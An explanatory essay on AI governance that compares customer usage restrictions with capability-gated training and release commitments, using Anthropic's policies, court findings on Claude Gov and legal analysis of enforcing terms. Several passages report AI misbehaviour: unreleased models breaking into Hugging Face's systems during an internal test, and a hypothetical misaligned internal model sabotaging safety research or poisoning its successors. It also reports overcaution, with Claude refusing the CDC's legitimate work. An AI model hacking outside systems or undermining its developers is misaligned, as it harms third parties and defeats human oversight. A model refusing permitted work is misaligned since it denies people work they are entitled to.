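# Customer usage restrictions compared with training and release commitments as AI safety measures

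## What usage restrictions and release commitments each govern

Companies that build large AI models limit the harm those models can do mainly through usage restrictions and capability-gated commitments. A usage restriction is any limit a developer places on a customer's use of a model, whether by published policy, contract or technical means. In a capability-gated commitment, the developer chooses a capability threshold, the level of model ability at which stronger protection becomes necessary, and promises not to train, use or release a model past it until stated safeguards are in place. Developers publish these commitments in frontier safety frameworks, along with their thresholds, safeguards and decision procedures.

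Usage restrictions are the older of the two. Libraries, schools and websites had them long before AI developers did, and by April 2024 *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models* (Klyman, 2024) had collected policies from 30 AI developers. Capability-gated commitments date from September 2023, when Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, published its Responsible Scaling Policy. Anthropic (2026) describes the principle as "if-then", meaning that if a model passed a certain level of ability, for instance in biology that could help someone make a weapon, stricter safeguards had to follow. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted similar frameworks within months, and California, New York and the European Union later began to require them. Anthropic originally committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the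 next level, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research institute GovAI. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still contained a public commitment "not to train or deploy" dangerous models without adequate safeguards. In February 2026 the company rewrote the policy around what it thought it could achieve alone.

### One model from training to customer

A Claude model makes a convenient example, because Anthropic has made promises or taken decisions at every stage of its models' lives.

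Customers don't have the model while it is first being trained, so usage restrictions can't apply yet and only training commitments can. Training begins with pretraining, the long initial stage in which the model learns from an enormous body of data. Later stages include reinforcement learning, in which it learns by trial and error to earn a reward. On November 30, 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, disclosed that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that the main reasons were to secure the model's weights, the numerical parameters a thief would need to run it, and to improve its alignment, the match between its behavior and what its developers intend. According to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety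 concerns* (2026), the start moves from November to January, or later if Amodei is not satisfied by then.

That was a discretionary restraint on training. Amodei said that no security incident had prompted it and that the aim was "to hold ourselves to a higher standard of safety." A capability-gated commitment would have fixed the trigger and the required safeguards beforehand, so that outsiders could tell whether the company had kept its word. The training pauses of the previous summer were also discretionary. *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) reports that OpenAI stopped some training for two weeks after several of its models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company, during an internal test, and that Anthropic stopped training unreleased models for several weeks after two incidents of its own. OpenAI had also found that Astra,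 an unreleased model, posed potentially critical cybersecurity risks. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) quotes OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, as saying the company had always meant to act "if we felt" that capabilities were outrunning safety work, which is a trigger outsiders cannot check. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, made a similar complaint to Nolan, calling for predictable, verifiable pacing instead of "ad hoc decisions to slow down."

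Employees then start to use the model, often well before the public can. Internal deployment means use of a model inside the company that built it, before or without public release. In *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026) instead count any model that does privileged work inside the company, such as AI research, generating training data or maintaining core infrastructure, even if customers can buy the same model. They include these models because such work can be critical to safety whether or not the model is also sold. A misaligned or compromised model doing this work could distort safety research, insert vulnerabilities into code or poison the training data of its successors. Charnock and colleagues cite Anthropic's statement that staff used its Claude Mythos model widely during the later stages of its development.

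A promise "not to deploy" may or may not cover internal use. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), a primer on governing internal deployment, found that in most of the cases it covered, "deploy" could mean more than public or commercial release, and that some definitions expressly included internal use, so readers have to check the definition each time. Developers' promises about internal use are also often weaker than a condition that must be met before use begins. For example, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) requires the company to publish an analysis within 30 days of deciding that an internally deployed model poses significantly greater risks of certain kinds than any model it has publicly analyzed. This reporting duty doesn't require the company to stop using the model. Laws that address internal use take a similar approach. California's SB 53 requires developers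 to assess and manage catastrophic risk from internal use and submit quarterly summaries, and the EU's Code of Practice asks for a description of how the developer has used the model. Charnock and colleagues point out that neither specifies what information about internal deployments developers should disclose.

Two of Anthropic's practices apply before internal use. Its *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, covers a review process before internal deployment and monitoring afterwards. In November, Amodei announced that, as an experiment, the company will wait 14 days after training any model that "advances the frontier" before using it for research meant to make future models more capable. The wait ends after 14 days whatever the state of the safeguards, so it too falls short of a full capability-gated commitment.

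Release is the third point at which a commitment can act, and a developer can vary who gets a model and with what safeguards. On June 9, 2026, Anthropic launched one underlying model as two products. Claude Fable 5 went to everyone, with safeguards, and Claude Mythos 5 went to a small group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers, with some of those safeguards lifted. The company did the same with later versions. For the September pair, Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic described evaluations it ran before deployment under its Responsible Scaling Policy. By November, organizations in cybersecurity or biomedical research could apply for the less restricted model through verification programs, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). Later that month, Amodei wrote that the company had paused general release of new advanced models, as Eadicicco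 (2026) reports in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. Such a pause keeps a model from the public but does not by itself prevent the company's own staff from using it.

### Three ways to restrict a customer

Once a customer has access, usage restrictions take over. They come in three forms, which differ in what it takes to make them bite.

An acceptable-use policy, which some companies call a usage policy, is the published list of prohibited uses that customers accept as a condition of access. Developers make the list legally binding by writing it into their terms of service or a model's license, and they reserve the right to punish violations, for instance by reducing the number of queries a user may send or banning the account. Klyman counted 127 distinct prohibitions across 30 policies. The policy doesn't itself block prohibited requests, so a customer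 who ignores it will get an answer unless something else prevents it, and will face a penalty only if the developer notices.

Contract terms also restrict use, but each applies to one customer or distributor. The negotiated limits can be tighter or looser than the published policy. An "any lawful use" clause is at the loose end, with no limits from the developer beyond those set by law. Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon was over how far a government customer may insist on such freedom.

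A deployment control is a technical limit on a model in service, such as a filter, usage monitoring, an identity check or the suspension of an account. For example, Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) explained that, at launch, Claude Opus 4.8, a less capable model, would answer queries to Fable 5 on some sensitive topics. The safeguard triggered in under 5% of sessions on average and sometimes caught harmless requests. Anthropic accepted these errors in order to release the model quickly. This safeguard depends far more on whether customers can trick the filter than on whether they are willing to obey.

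Usage restrictions bind customers after the developer has granted them access, whereas capability-gated commitments bind the developer before it grants access.

Usage restrictions and release commitments overlap in one place, because a developer that promises not to release a model without safeguards will often meet that condition by adding deployment controls. Anthropic says it developed its classifiers, programs that scan what users send and what the model returns, to comply with its own framework's deployment standard, which dealt mainly with chemical and biological weapons. The classifiers restrict what customers can do, and they were also a condition for Anthropic to go ahead with release. Whether a developer has promised to keep a filter matters, because a company that installed one purely by choice can also choose to remove it.

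Usage restrictions also address a much wider range of harms than release commitments do. Anthropic confines its Responsible Scaling Policy to catastrophic risks and leaves other concerns to its usage policy and other work. In Klyman's sample of 30 acceptable-use policies, 26 expressly prohibited misinformation or disinformation and the same number prohibited harassment or abuse, while only seven named weapons.

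### How the form of access changes control

The practical meaning of a usage restriction depends heavily on whose computers run the model. The first two rows below cover hosted access, where the model runs on computers that belong to the developer or its cloud partner.

| Form of access | Who runs the model | What the developer can do once use begins |
|---|---|---|
| Hosted by the developer | The developer | Monitor, filter, suspend the account, withdraw the model |
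| Hosted by a third-party cloud | The cloud partner | The same, so far as its agreement with the partner allows |
| Installed on a customer's closed network | The customer | Rely on the contract and on the refusals trained into the model |
| Open weights | Anyone who downloads them | Take legal action under the license |

When a developer hosts its model directly, every request passes through its systems, and all three forms of restriction can operate together. Developers also distribute their models through cloud companies such as Amazon, Microsoft and Google, and through smaller platforms, under custom contracts that often contain their own use restrictions. Klyman found it unclear how far those contracts alter the developer's published policy. A customer who buys through a cloud service may therefore be subject to terms that only the developer and the cloud company have read.

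On a closed network, the customer holds the machines and usually the logs. Klyman's survey includes one developer that worked this way, the German company Aleph Alpha, which gave customers the model's weights to run on their own premises. Unless the contract provides for audits or a remote connection, the developer cannot see or interrupt a prohibited use, though it can bring a claim for breach if it learns of one. It can also shape the model before handing it over, by filtering training data and training the model to refuse certain requests. Those trained refusals remain in the weights the customer receives. Klyman calls the rules behind such training a model behavior policy because they govern the model's conduct, whereas an acceptable-use policy governs the user's.

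Even that protection is unreliable when a model's weights are open, because anyone who downloads them can alter them. Twelve of Klyman's 30 developers released the weights of their main models openly, and many of them attached use restrictions. More than 3,000 models on Hugging Face used the license that Meta wrote for Llama 2. Such a license may have legal force against a business that can be found and sued, but it has little against an anonymous user, and the developer cannot recall copies already made. The safety of an open-weight model therefore depends almost entirely on what the developer does before release, and a release commitment has to provide protection that comes partly from deployment controls when a model is hosted.

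Usage restrictions also do not constrain someone who steals a closed model's weights. The thief has accepted no policy, has signed no contract, and can run the model without the developer's filters. This is why weight security is among the conditions for training and release, and why Anthropic gave it as a main reason for its six-week delay.

### Four questions to ask of a promise

The same four questions apply to usage restrictions and to commitments about training or release: who can enforce the measure, who can change or override it, how it has held under pressure, and what harm it can prevent. A single measure can look strong on one question and weak on another.

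Where Anthropic hosts Fable 5, for example, it can enforce the model's filter against every customer at once, without going to court. It can also change the filter whenever it likes, subject to its own framework, and at launch it said it was working to reduce the number of harmless requests caught. The filter comes under pressure from users who try to get around it and from paying customers whom it obstructs. It can stop a customer from getting help with a cyberattack, but it could not have stopped the break-in at Hugging Face, because the models were acting inside their developer's own test and no customer was involved.

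The 14-day wait is almost the opposite case. Anthropic adopted it voluntarily and enforces it itself, and it called the wait experimental, which leaves it room to drop the commitment. Amodei also wants a law that would block the training or deployment of models past certain thresholds unless safety and security had improved to match, which would give enforcement to someone other than the company. The wait has no record yet, since Anthropic announced it only on November 30, 2026. It is likely to come under pressure, because Amodei says leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and the two weeks will apply again to every model that advances the frontier. The wait does nothing about misuse by customers, but it gives Anthropic some time to notice a fault in a model before the model starts work on its successors, a danger no acceptable-use policy addresses. Amodei (2026) draws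 a similar distinction in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, where he writes that misuse depends on the safeguards developers put in place and how they test them, while loss of control depends on how carefully they train a model, how well they can see what it is doing, and whether they are "willing (or required) to hold it back when something looks wrong."

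## How to read a usage restriction and tell whether it can be enforced

The surveillance rule in Anthropic's *Usage Policy* is a good example of a usage restriction whose scope depends on several parts of the text. Anthropic forbids customers to target or track a person "without that person's consent" by monitoring, for example, their location, biometrics, communications or associations, and lists facial recognition, battlefield management and predictive policing as examples. It exempts tracking that people have agreed to, such as fraud checks on a bank account, and aggregated or anonymized analysis, as long as neither serves a purpose the rule prohibits. Elsewhere in the policy, Anthropic reserves the right to agree different terms with certain government customers. A bank may therefore use Claude to monitor consenting customers' accounts for fraud, but a police force may not use it to follow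 a suspect, and what an intelligence agency may do can depend on an unpublished contract.

### The words that decide a case

A qualifying word in a restriction often matters more than the name of the harm. Gizmodo's *Anthropic Wants to Be the One Good AI Company in Trump's America* cites an earlier OpenAI policy that restricted the "unauthorized monitoring of individuals" and so may have allowed monitoring that the law authorizes. Anthropic's restriction depends on whether the person tracked consents, and a warrant does not provide that consent.

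Words about intent have a similar effect. In Google's *Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy*, several of the prohibitions on misleading content, including one on misleading claims about harmful health practices, apply only when someone acts "in order to deceive". Anthropic bans creating or spreading false or misleading medical information without that condition. Someone who sincerely believes in a quack cure and asks for a leaflet promoting it would therefore break Anthropic's rule as written, but probably not Google's rule on health claims. Google's wording is more lenient toward honest mistakes, but it is harder to enforce because a reviewer who sees only the prompts and answers must work out what the user meant to do with them.

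Anthropic defines some of its terms precisely. It lists eleven areas, including medicine, credit, housing and employment, in which a recommendation from Claude counts as high-risk. Customers can use Claude for these recommendations only if a qualified person with authority to change the recommendation reviews it first and the individual concerned knows that AI was involved. An employer needs such a reviewer to have Claude rank job applicants, but not to have it explain employment law. Anthropic waives the review for some decisions that wholly favor the individual, such as paying an insurance claim. It bans customers from having Claude suggest whom the police should arrest, even with human review.

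Other restrictions rely on undefined terms. Anthropic also prohibits "sustained and needless abusive or cruel behavior toward our models", but the policy defines neither "sustained" nor "needless". Customers therefore have little guidance on what is prohibited, and the company can decide what the words meant after the behavior has occurred.

Whether a restriction can be enforced also depends on the kind of document it is in. Klyman contrasts acceptable-use policies with model cards, the fact sheets that developers publish alongside many models. A model card may list certain uses as out of scope, but it is not a contract, so a customer who ignores it has broken no promise. OpenAI says in its published principles for national security and law enforcement work that it "will not support" mass domestic surveillance, or high-stakes decisions without appropriate human judgment. These principles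 concern OpenAI's own conduct, and they bind a customer only if the company writes them into that customer's terms.

Klyman's 2024 study is a useful guide to how developers drafted these documents at the time, but its counts can understate what a policy prohibited. He recorded a category of prohibited use only where a policy used nearly identical language for it, so a developer that covered weapons solely through a general ban on illegal activity would not have been among the seven that named them. Anthropic had the longest list, with 69 prohibited uses, while the startup Writer had 14. A long list gives customers better notice, but the difference in length overstates the difference in what the policies prohibited, because most of them also had a general ban on breaking the law.

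Klyman named Anthropic among the developers that expressly prohibited political campaigning and lobbying. Anthropic later relaxed this rule, and its *Usage policy update* says the new approach permits legitimate political discourse and research but not misleading or invasive activity. The current rules prohibit specific deceptions, such as mass automated calls to voters that conceal their artificial origin. By October 2025, OpenAI had moved to requiring permission for national security work. Its *Usage policies* of that date barred intelligence and national security uses "without our review and approval", but outsiders can't tell from this wording which uses OpenAI has approved.

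### Whom the terms bind

Anthropic's usage policy applies to anyone who submits inputs to its products, including individuals, businesses that build on Claude, customers who reach it through a cloud company or reseller, and the people who use those customers' products. The policy applies in addition to Anthropic's separate terms of service for individual and commercial plans. Users are also responsible under the policy for anything done by agents they deploy, including through a browser or a connected system.

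Declaring that a policy applies to someone doesn't by itself create a contract with that person. Developers therefore ask their direct customers to pass the terms on, and the strength of that request varies. Anthropic's March 2024 terms for businesses that used Claude through Google's cloud required the customer to comply with the policy and to use "reasonable efforts" to see that its own users did too (Anthropic, 2024). Because the customer only had to try to make its users comply, it could have met this duty by giving them clear rules and acting on complaints, even if one of them later misused the model. Anthropic's terms for buyers who go through Carahsoft, a reseller to US government agencies, are stricter and allow the customer and its users to use the service only in compliance with the policy.

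OpenAI lets people build and publish customized versions of ChatGPT, called GPTs. OpenAI's *Service terms* require the builder to make sure that any outside service the GPT connects to follows OpenAI's rules. They also let OpenAI remove a GPT at any time, for any reason, without notice. Because OpenAI doesn't have to prove anything about the builder first, removal is much more dependable than a claim for breach of contract.

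Henderson and Lemley (2025) stress in *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* that a contract binds only the people who agreed to it. If a user posts a model's answers online, the developer's terms generally don't restrict what anyone who finds them there can do with them.

Exceptions deserve as much attention as prohibitions. Some apply to anyone who meets the description, such as Anthropic's exception for security testing authorized by the system's owner. Others, such as those under Anthropic's verification programs, require an application. Google has broader discretion to make exceptions on educational, documentary, scientific or artistic grounds. According to Google's *We're updating our Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy*, the revision that added language on exceptions did not change how the company enforces its rules.

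Government exceptions are the hardest to follow from outside. Anthropic's *Expanding access to Claude for government*, published around the time of its Claude 3 models, said the company had written contractual exceptions that let selected agencies use Claude for legally authorized foreign intelligence analysis. Its bans on weapons design, censorship, disinformation campaigns and malicious cyber operations stayed in place. The exceptions applied only to models at AI Safety Level 2 under its Responsible Scaling Policy, an unusual case in which the company's assessment of a model's capabilities determined which usage rules it could loosen. Court records later showed that by January 2026 the version for the Pentagon's suppliers also permitted offensive cyber operations and certain intelligence collection. Anyone relying on the public policy could not have known this. Klyman had warned that a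 company and its customer would know what a private contract allows while regulators and the public assume that the published policy applies.

### Enforcement on hosted models

When a developer hosts a model, it first uses software to detect misuse. According to the help page for its *Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy*, Google uses automated systems and human review to look for behavior that suggests misuse. Anthropic's Safeguards Team handles detection and monitoring, and the company also runs real-time safeguards that can block or limit an answer.

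A blocked request is weak evidence of wrongdoing, and Anthropic tells users that a block does not by itself indicate a violation. An answer also doesn't mean that the developer permits the use. Henderson and Lemley found that models answered requests for medical, financial and legal advice even where the developer's terms barred using them for professional advice, and that developers had built no safeguards for some of their prohibitions.

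After detection, someone has to find out whether the activity broke a rule, and the deciding fact may lie outside the conversation. A request to probe a network for weaknesses is legitimate if the network's owner has authorized the test. A medical recommendation complies with Anthropic's policy if a qualified person reviews it before the patient relies on it, but that review happens in the customer's clinic, so Anthropic can't confirm it by monitoring prompts. Closer monitoring also means examining potentially confidential material, as Henderson and Lemley point out, and Klyman adds that strict enforcement can make a model refuse more harmless requests.

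If Anthropic suspects a violation, it may warn the user or slow, limit, suspend or end their access. It can do this without going to court or waiting for proof that meets a legal standard. Its policy doesn't specify which violation brings which penalty. OpenAI used the same kind of power in January 2024, when it cited its usage policies and banned the account of a developer who had built a chatbot for a political action committee that imitated Dean Phillips, then a presidential candidate. The violation was easy to spot because the chatbot was meant to talk to voters. OpenAI has also reported finding foreign influence campaigns on its systems, run by users who had strong reasons to hide what they were doing.

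Suspension blocks only an account. The person behind it may come back through a different one, so Anthropic separately forbids banned users from doing this. If a company has built Claude into a product with thousands of users, suspending the company because of a few of them also cuts off everyone else, so the AI developer may well prefer to press the company to deal with the offenders itself.

Outsiders have had little information for judging enforcement. In the 2023 Foundation Model Transparency Index, a Stanford survey of ten leading developers, only three disclosed how they enforced their acceptable-use policies, and only two gave users any justification for enforcement actions. Anthropic and Google now describe their methods in general terms, and OpenAI's October 2025 policy pointed users to an appeal form. General descriptions don't show how often enforcement succeeds. A count of suspended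 accounts wouldn't show this either, because it includes only the violations that a company noticed and chose to punish, so a rise could mean more misuse or better detection. A reader would also want an independent estimate of how much misuse the company missed, and the share of suspensions it reversed on appeal.

The law mostly leaves developers free to decide how strictly to enforce their usage restrictions. Klyman notes that the EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to disclose their acceptable-use policies to regulators and to companies that build on the models, but does not require them to enforce those policies. The voluntary commitments that leading companies made to the White House in 2023 did not require enforcement either. China went further that year and required providers of generative AI services to act against illegal use by warning users, limiting functions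 or suspending service.

Usage restrictions are harder for a developer to enforce when customers use its model through an intermediary. Under its 2024 terms for customers on Google's cloud, Anthropic received usage data to monitor compliance, such as notifications about the volume of a customer's use, but not what the customer had written. Unusual volume can suggest a problem but can't show what it is. To learn more, Anthropic had to request information from the customer, who had to cooperate with reasonable requests, so the investigation depended partly on the customer's honesty. The cloud company runs the machines and may be better able to investigate, if its own agreements allow it.

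### Claude Gov and the CDC

The best public evidence about enforcement on a closed network comes from Anthropic's lawsuit over its designation as a supply-chain risk, a finding that bars a company from supplying certain national security systems. The *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, August 27, 2026) compares the commercial version of Claude with Claude Gov, the family of models the Pentagon has used through Anthropic's partners since March 2025.

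Commercial Claude has three layers of protection. Anthropic trains the model to follow human values and intentions more reliably, runs safeguards that can detect harmful activity in real time and sometimes intervene, and has customers agree to the usage policy. Claude Gov has some of these protections, but its safeguards are much weaker. A monitoring tool records a risk score for each prompt, but it cannot intervene or affect the model's behavior, and Anthropic has no access to the scores.

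The third layer on Claude Gov is a special usage policy with fewer restrictions than the commercial one. It has always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, the two limits central to Anthropic's later dispute with the Pentagon. The court called this policy "a purely contractual limit". Anthropic cannot enforce it by technical means and cannot directly see how the Pentagon uses the model.

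Anthropic cannot detect a violation itself, because it cannot see the prompts or the risk scores. If someone else reports one, Anthropic can ask questions but has no records of its own to check the answers against. It also cannot suspend the service, because it cannot "access, alter, or shut down" a model once it is in place. Its only remaining option is a claim for breach of contract. The Pentagon's platform partners agreed to the usage policy, and a senior Pentagon official referred to Anthropic's contract with "our Prime contractor". Anthropic's most direct claim would therefore probably be against a contractor, whatever the soldiers or analysts using the model had done.

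Much of this account rests on a declaration by Anthropic's head of public sector, and the company had an interest in showing that it held no hidden controls. The government had just as strong an interest in showing the opposite, but it offered no evidence to rebut the declaration. In a March 2026 declaration, the Pentagon official Emil Michael had called it "reasonably likely" that Anthropic would alter or shut off Claude before or during a military operation. In his second declaration, a week later, he dropped that claim and discussed only the risks of model updates.

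Anthropic therefore influences Claude before delivery. Claude doesn't change once in use, so to update it, the company has to train a new model that completely replaces the old one. Cloud providers and the Pentagon test each replacement before approving it for operations, without Anthropic's supervision. Anthropic could in principle train a future version to refuse more requests, but training is an imprecise way to enforce these limits. The Pentagon's policy permits analysis of foreign intelligence and prohibits mass surveillance of Americans, yet both may involve the same steps applied to different people's data. A model that receives one task at a time may be unable to distinguish between them.

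OpenAI has used this weakness as a selling point, saying that other laboratories relied mainly on usage policies to safeguard national security work and that its own agreement with the Pentagon has more protection. The criticism is partly fair where a contract is the only safeguard, although any developer that hands over a model and can no longer see how it is used faces the same difficulty.

The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) had the opposite problem in 2025, when Claude refused some of its prompts. The agency was using the general commercial model instead of a Claude Gov model. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, once Anthropic learned of the refusals, it worked with the government and outside partners to make the model usable for the agency's mission. The judge found no sign that the CDC thought Anthropic had introduced the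 limits maliciously or negligently, or that the agency was unhappy with how the company had resolved the matter.

The commercial protections applied automatically, so they blocked the CDC's legitimate work without anyone there breaking a rule. There was no reliable way to tell that the customer's purpose was legitimate. The Claude Gov policy doesn't block any legitimate work, but it would let a prohibited use go ahead without Anthropic knowing. Which mistake is worse depends on the harm the restriction is meant to prevent. A few days of refused queries may be acceptable if the safeguard keeps help with a biological weapon from the wrong person, but much less so if it only prevents plagiarism. Verification programs are meant to reduce refusals of legitimate work by letting a developer establish who the customer is before it relaxes a safeguard.

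### Open weights

A developer that publishes its weights has no accounts to monitor or suspend, and it learns of misuse from the news, victims or researchers. Henderson and Lemley report that Meta sent takedown notices to websites hosting unofficial copies of its Llama model, but eventually gave up as copies multiplied and recipients began to contest the notices. The license for the image model Stable Diffusion prohibited harassing or defaming people, yet users adapted open image models to make intimate pictures of people without their consent. As of 2025, no developer had sued over such pictures. The San Francisco city attorney sued the operators of websites that offered them, but under public law rather than a license.

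California's AI Transparency Act nonetheless relies on licenses. It requires developers to include a contract term obliging licensees to preserve a system's ability to mark its output as AI-generated. A developer that knows a licensee has removed this ability must revoke the license within 96 hours. Henderson and Lemley doubt that this will achieve much with open weights, because a company that revokes a license may have no legal means to make the licensee stop using the model.

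An unenforced license can still influence behavior. Klyman argues that most companies and individuals are not bad actors and may follow a clear policy even when nobody checks. A business with lawyers may also comply to avoid a lawsuit it would probably win. The same caution also discourages independent researchers who test models for safety problems, whom developers should want to encourage. Klyman cites research showing that none of seven major developers gave these researchers a comprehensive exemption, and over 350 researchers and advocates signed a letter asking for one.

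### What a developer could argue in court

Henderson, a computer scientist at Princeton, and Lemley, a law professor at Stanford, examined each claim a developer might bring under US law and concluded that most would face serious obstacles. When they wrote, no developer had tried to enforce its terms by seeking damages or an injunction, so their conclusions are predictions about untested law.

Henderson and Lemley's central point is that developers may have no copyright with which to enforce their restrictions. A copyright license permits someone to do what would otherwise infringe, and the owner enforces its conditions by threatening to withdraw that permission. Without copyright, the user doesn't need permission, so the threat has no force. Developers generally claim no ownership of what their models produce, and the US Copyright Office has so far treated works without a human author as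 outside copyright. The weights may not qualify either. A developer could compare them to compiled software, which copyright protects even though people can't read it. Henderson and Lemley answer that compiled software is a translation of code that a programmer wrote, whereas an automated process produces a model's weights, and nobody chooses the individual numbers to express anything. Copyright probably does protect the code that runs a model, but users can replace it with other code that does the same job.

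That leaves contract law as the most promising way to enforce a restriction. The developer must first show that the user agreed to the terms. American courts usually enforce terms that people accept by clicking a button, but not terms that are only posted on a website. Notices near a sign-in button saying that use is subject to the terms fall in between. Anthropic requires new account holders to accept its terms, so it should be able to show agreement easily. Agreement is harder to show for open models, because people often upload copies with the license altered or missing.

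A valid contract may still fail because of preemption, the rule that federal law overrides conflicting state law. Contract claims arise under state law, so a court may refuse to enforce a contract that in effect creates a private copyright in material that federal law leaves free to copy. The federal appeals court in Chicago tends to let such contracts stand, while the one in New York more often finds them preempted. In 2024 William Alsup, a federal judge in California, rejected claims by X, the social media company, against a firm that collected and sold public posts. He reasoned that X was using its terms of service to control information it had no right to keep from others.

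Henderson and Lemley expect this reasoning to apply most strongly to bans on using a model's output to train competing models, since those bans restrict little besides copying. Restrictions on harmful use are more likely to be enforceable. Henderson and Lemley imagine OpenAI suing a group for breaching its terms by using ChatGPT in a disinformation campaign. The group would reply that it had only copied and displayed text, which copyright law governs, and that OpenAI didn't own the text anyway. OpenAI could answer that it objected to the deception, not the copying. They think a court would be less likely to accept that answer for a vague rule, but might well accept it for a specific and narrow one. Even if it did, OpenAI would have to prove its losses, and it is not obvious how a court would calculate them.

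The remaining claims are weaker still.

| Claim | What the developer would argue | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Digital Millennium Copyright Act | The user got around a technical protection | The law protects copyrighted works, and the Copyright Office does not regard bypassing a model's guardrails as a violation |
| Computer Fraud and Abuse Act | The user went beyond authorized access | The Supreme Court held in 2021 that misusing access one lawfully has is not enough |
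| Trespass to chattels | The user interfered with the developer's servers | California requires injury to the property itself, such as damage to a server |
| Unfair competition or unjust enrichment | The user profited unfairly from the output | Copyright law usually preempts claims based on copying |
| Trade secrets | The user took confidential information | The developer has shared the output with the public, and the law permits reverse engineering |

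AI companies also have a strategic reason to avoid enforcing their terms in court. They trained their models on material from websites, many of which now forbid this in their own terms. If a developer persuaded a judge to enforce online terms strictly, websites could use the precedent against it. If it lost, the ruling might weaken everyone's terms, including its own. Henderson and Lemley would prefer legislatures to decide which uses of AI to prohibit, partly because a company's terms aren't subject to any public process and partly because companies may be quicker to enforce the clauses that protect their business than the ones that protect other people.

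Their analysis matters less for hosted models, where the developer can close an account even if a court would award it nothing. It also applies mainly to standard terms that a company imposes on the public. In the X case, Alsup set aside contracts negotiated at arm's length between sophisticated parties, and a supplier to the Pentagon could hardly claim not to have noticed the terms. The limits on Claude Gov may therefore be easier to enforce in court than the policy an ordinary user accepts at sign-up. But Anthropic would first have to learn of a violation, most likely from someone inside the government or one of its contractors.

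## How to read a commitment tied to model capabilities

A developer that makes a commitment tied to model capabilities also decides when the commitment applies. It names a threat, sets a capability threshold, tests the model and judges whether the model has crossed it. If so, the developer applies safeguards and then decides whether to continue training, let its own staff use the model or release it. The commitment usually covers only the end of this process, but the developer's earlier judgements, such as where to set the threshold, can prevent it from ever taking effect.

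### From a threat to a decision

If a developer leaves a danger off its list of threats, no later step can catch it. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on July 8, has thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, misaligned models and automated research, but none for cyberattacks. Anthropic withheld an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview, from the public because of its hacking ability, but the policy did not require this, as the GitHub user hugobowne notes in *Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP)*. In *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz finds the lack of a cyberattack threshold odd. He understands the argument that cyberattacks alone are not catastrophic enough to qualify, but thinks Anthropic has to deal with them in practice.

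The threshold then describes what a model must be able to do to pose the threat. Anthropic has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model crosses the known-weapons threshold if it can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, make and use a weapon that could do catastrophic damage. It crosses the novel-weapons threshold if a well-resourced team could use it in place of one of the world's few leading specialists. Neither definition contains a number that would settle a close case. Anthropic rewrote the novel-weapons threshold in May 2026, saying the new version tracked the threat better. Mowshowitz accepts that the main scenario is a model supplying scarce expertise, but worries that Anthropic now considers only that scenario.

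Test results rarely show directly whether a model has reached the capability named in a commitment. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 reports scores of 0.81 and 0.87 on two long virology tasks, just above the 0.80 that the company considers notable. On virology questions with images, the model scored 0.58, while experts averaged 0.221. A third test asked the model to design DNA that would get past the screening systems of gene-synthesis companies, and it met every criterion for only one of ten viruses. Anthropic plans to drop that test because it increasingly doubts that the results indicate whether a design would work in a laboratory.

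For novel weapons, Anthropic relied more on people. One exercise gave five teams 16 hours to plan a defense against an engineered crop disease. Each team paired a biologist with an expert in using language models, and only two of the five biologists specialized in plant disease. The specialists' teams scored slightly higher overall, but graders could not reliably tell their plans from the others, and the best generalist team beat one specialist team on every measure. Seven of nine participants said the task would have been impossible without the model. This suggests that a model can replace some scarce expertise, though specialists still caught technical problems it missed. Experts who tried to plan attacks with the model found that it produced few original ideas and often overstated what a design could do. None of them rated its help as equal to a world-leading specialist's.

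Anthropic concluded "with some uncertainty" that Mythos 5.1 had not crossed the novel-weapons threshold. It also had doubts about the known-weapons threshold, but there it treated the model as having crossed. The burden of proof matters because a developer that has to show a model is below a threshold will apply safeguards earlier than one that waits for proof that the model is above it. In February 2026, Anthropic acknowledged that ruling out that a model had crossed its automated-research threshold required more subjective assessments than it would like.

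A verdict on whether a model meets a capability threshold can also matter less than it appears to. Anthropic decided that Mythos 5.1 fell short of the novel-weapons threshold but still restricted access to some advanced biology research, as it had with Mythos 5.

Someone also has to judge whether the safeguards are adequate. Earlier versions of Anthropic's policy defined AI Safety Levels, each with its own list of controls. The company now finds such lists too rigid for future models and asks for a strong argument that the risk is low. This lets it adopt better methods as they appear, but Anthropic concedes that developers may have very different ideas of a good assessment.

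A safeguard also has to be switched on. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that Anthropic's biological-weapons classifiers did not run on some contractor traffic from May 2025 to April 2026. About 50,000 people had access, according to Mowshowitz, and the classifiers were off because the traffic was labeled as internal use. Whether this broke the policy is debatable, because since October 2024 Anthropic had allowed internal use to rely on access controls and monitoring instead of the safeguards it required for the general public. But few readers would have taken "internal" to include 50,000 contractors.

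The final decision can differ from one stage to the next. According to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026), Anthropic does not plan to release Model 2, an internal system somewhat more capable than Mythos 5. Its staff do use the model, however. Anthropic first allowed limited use in places with better controls, after a short review consisting mainly of discussions among key people. Much of the evidence for such reviews comes from earlier versions of a model, because the finished version has only just come out of training.

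### Anthropic's four thresholds

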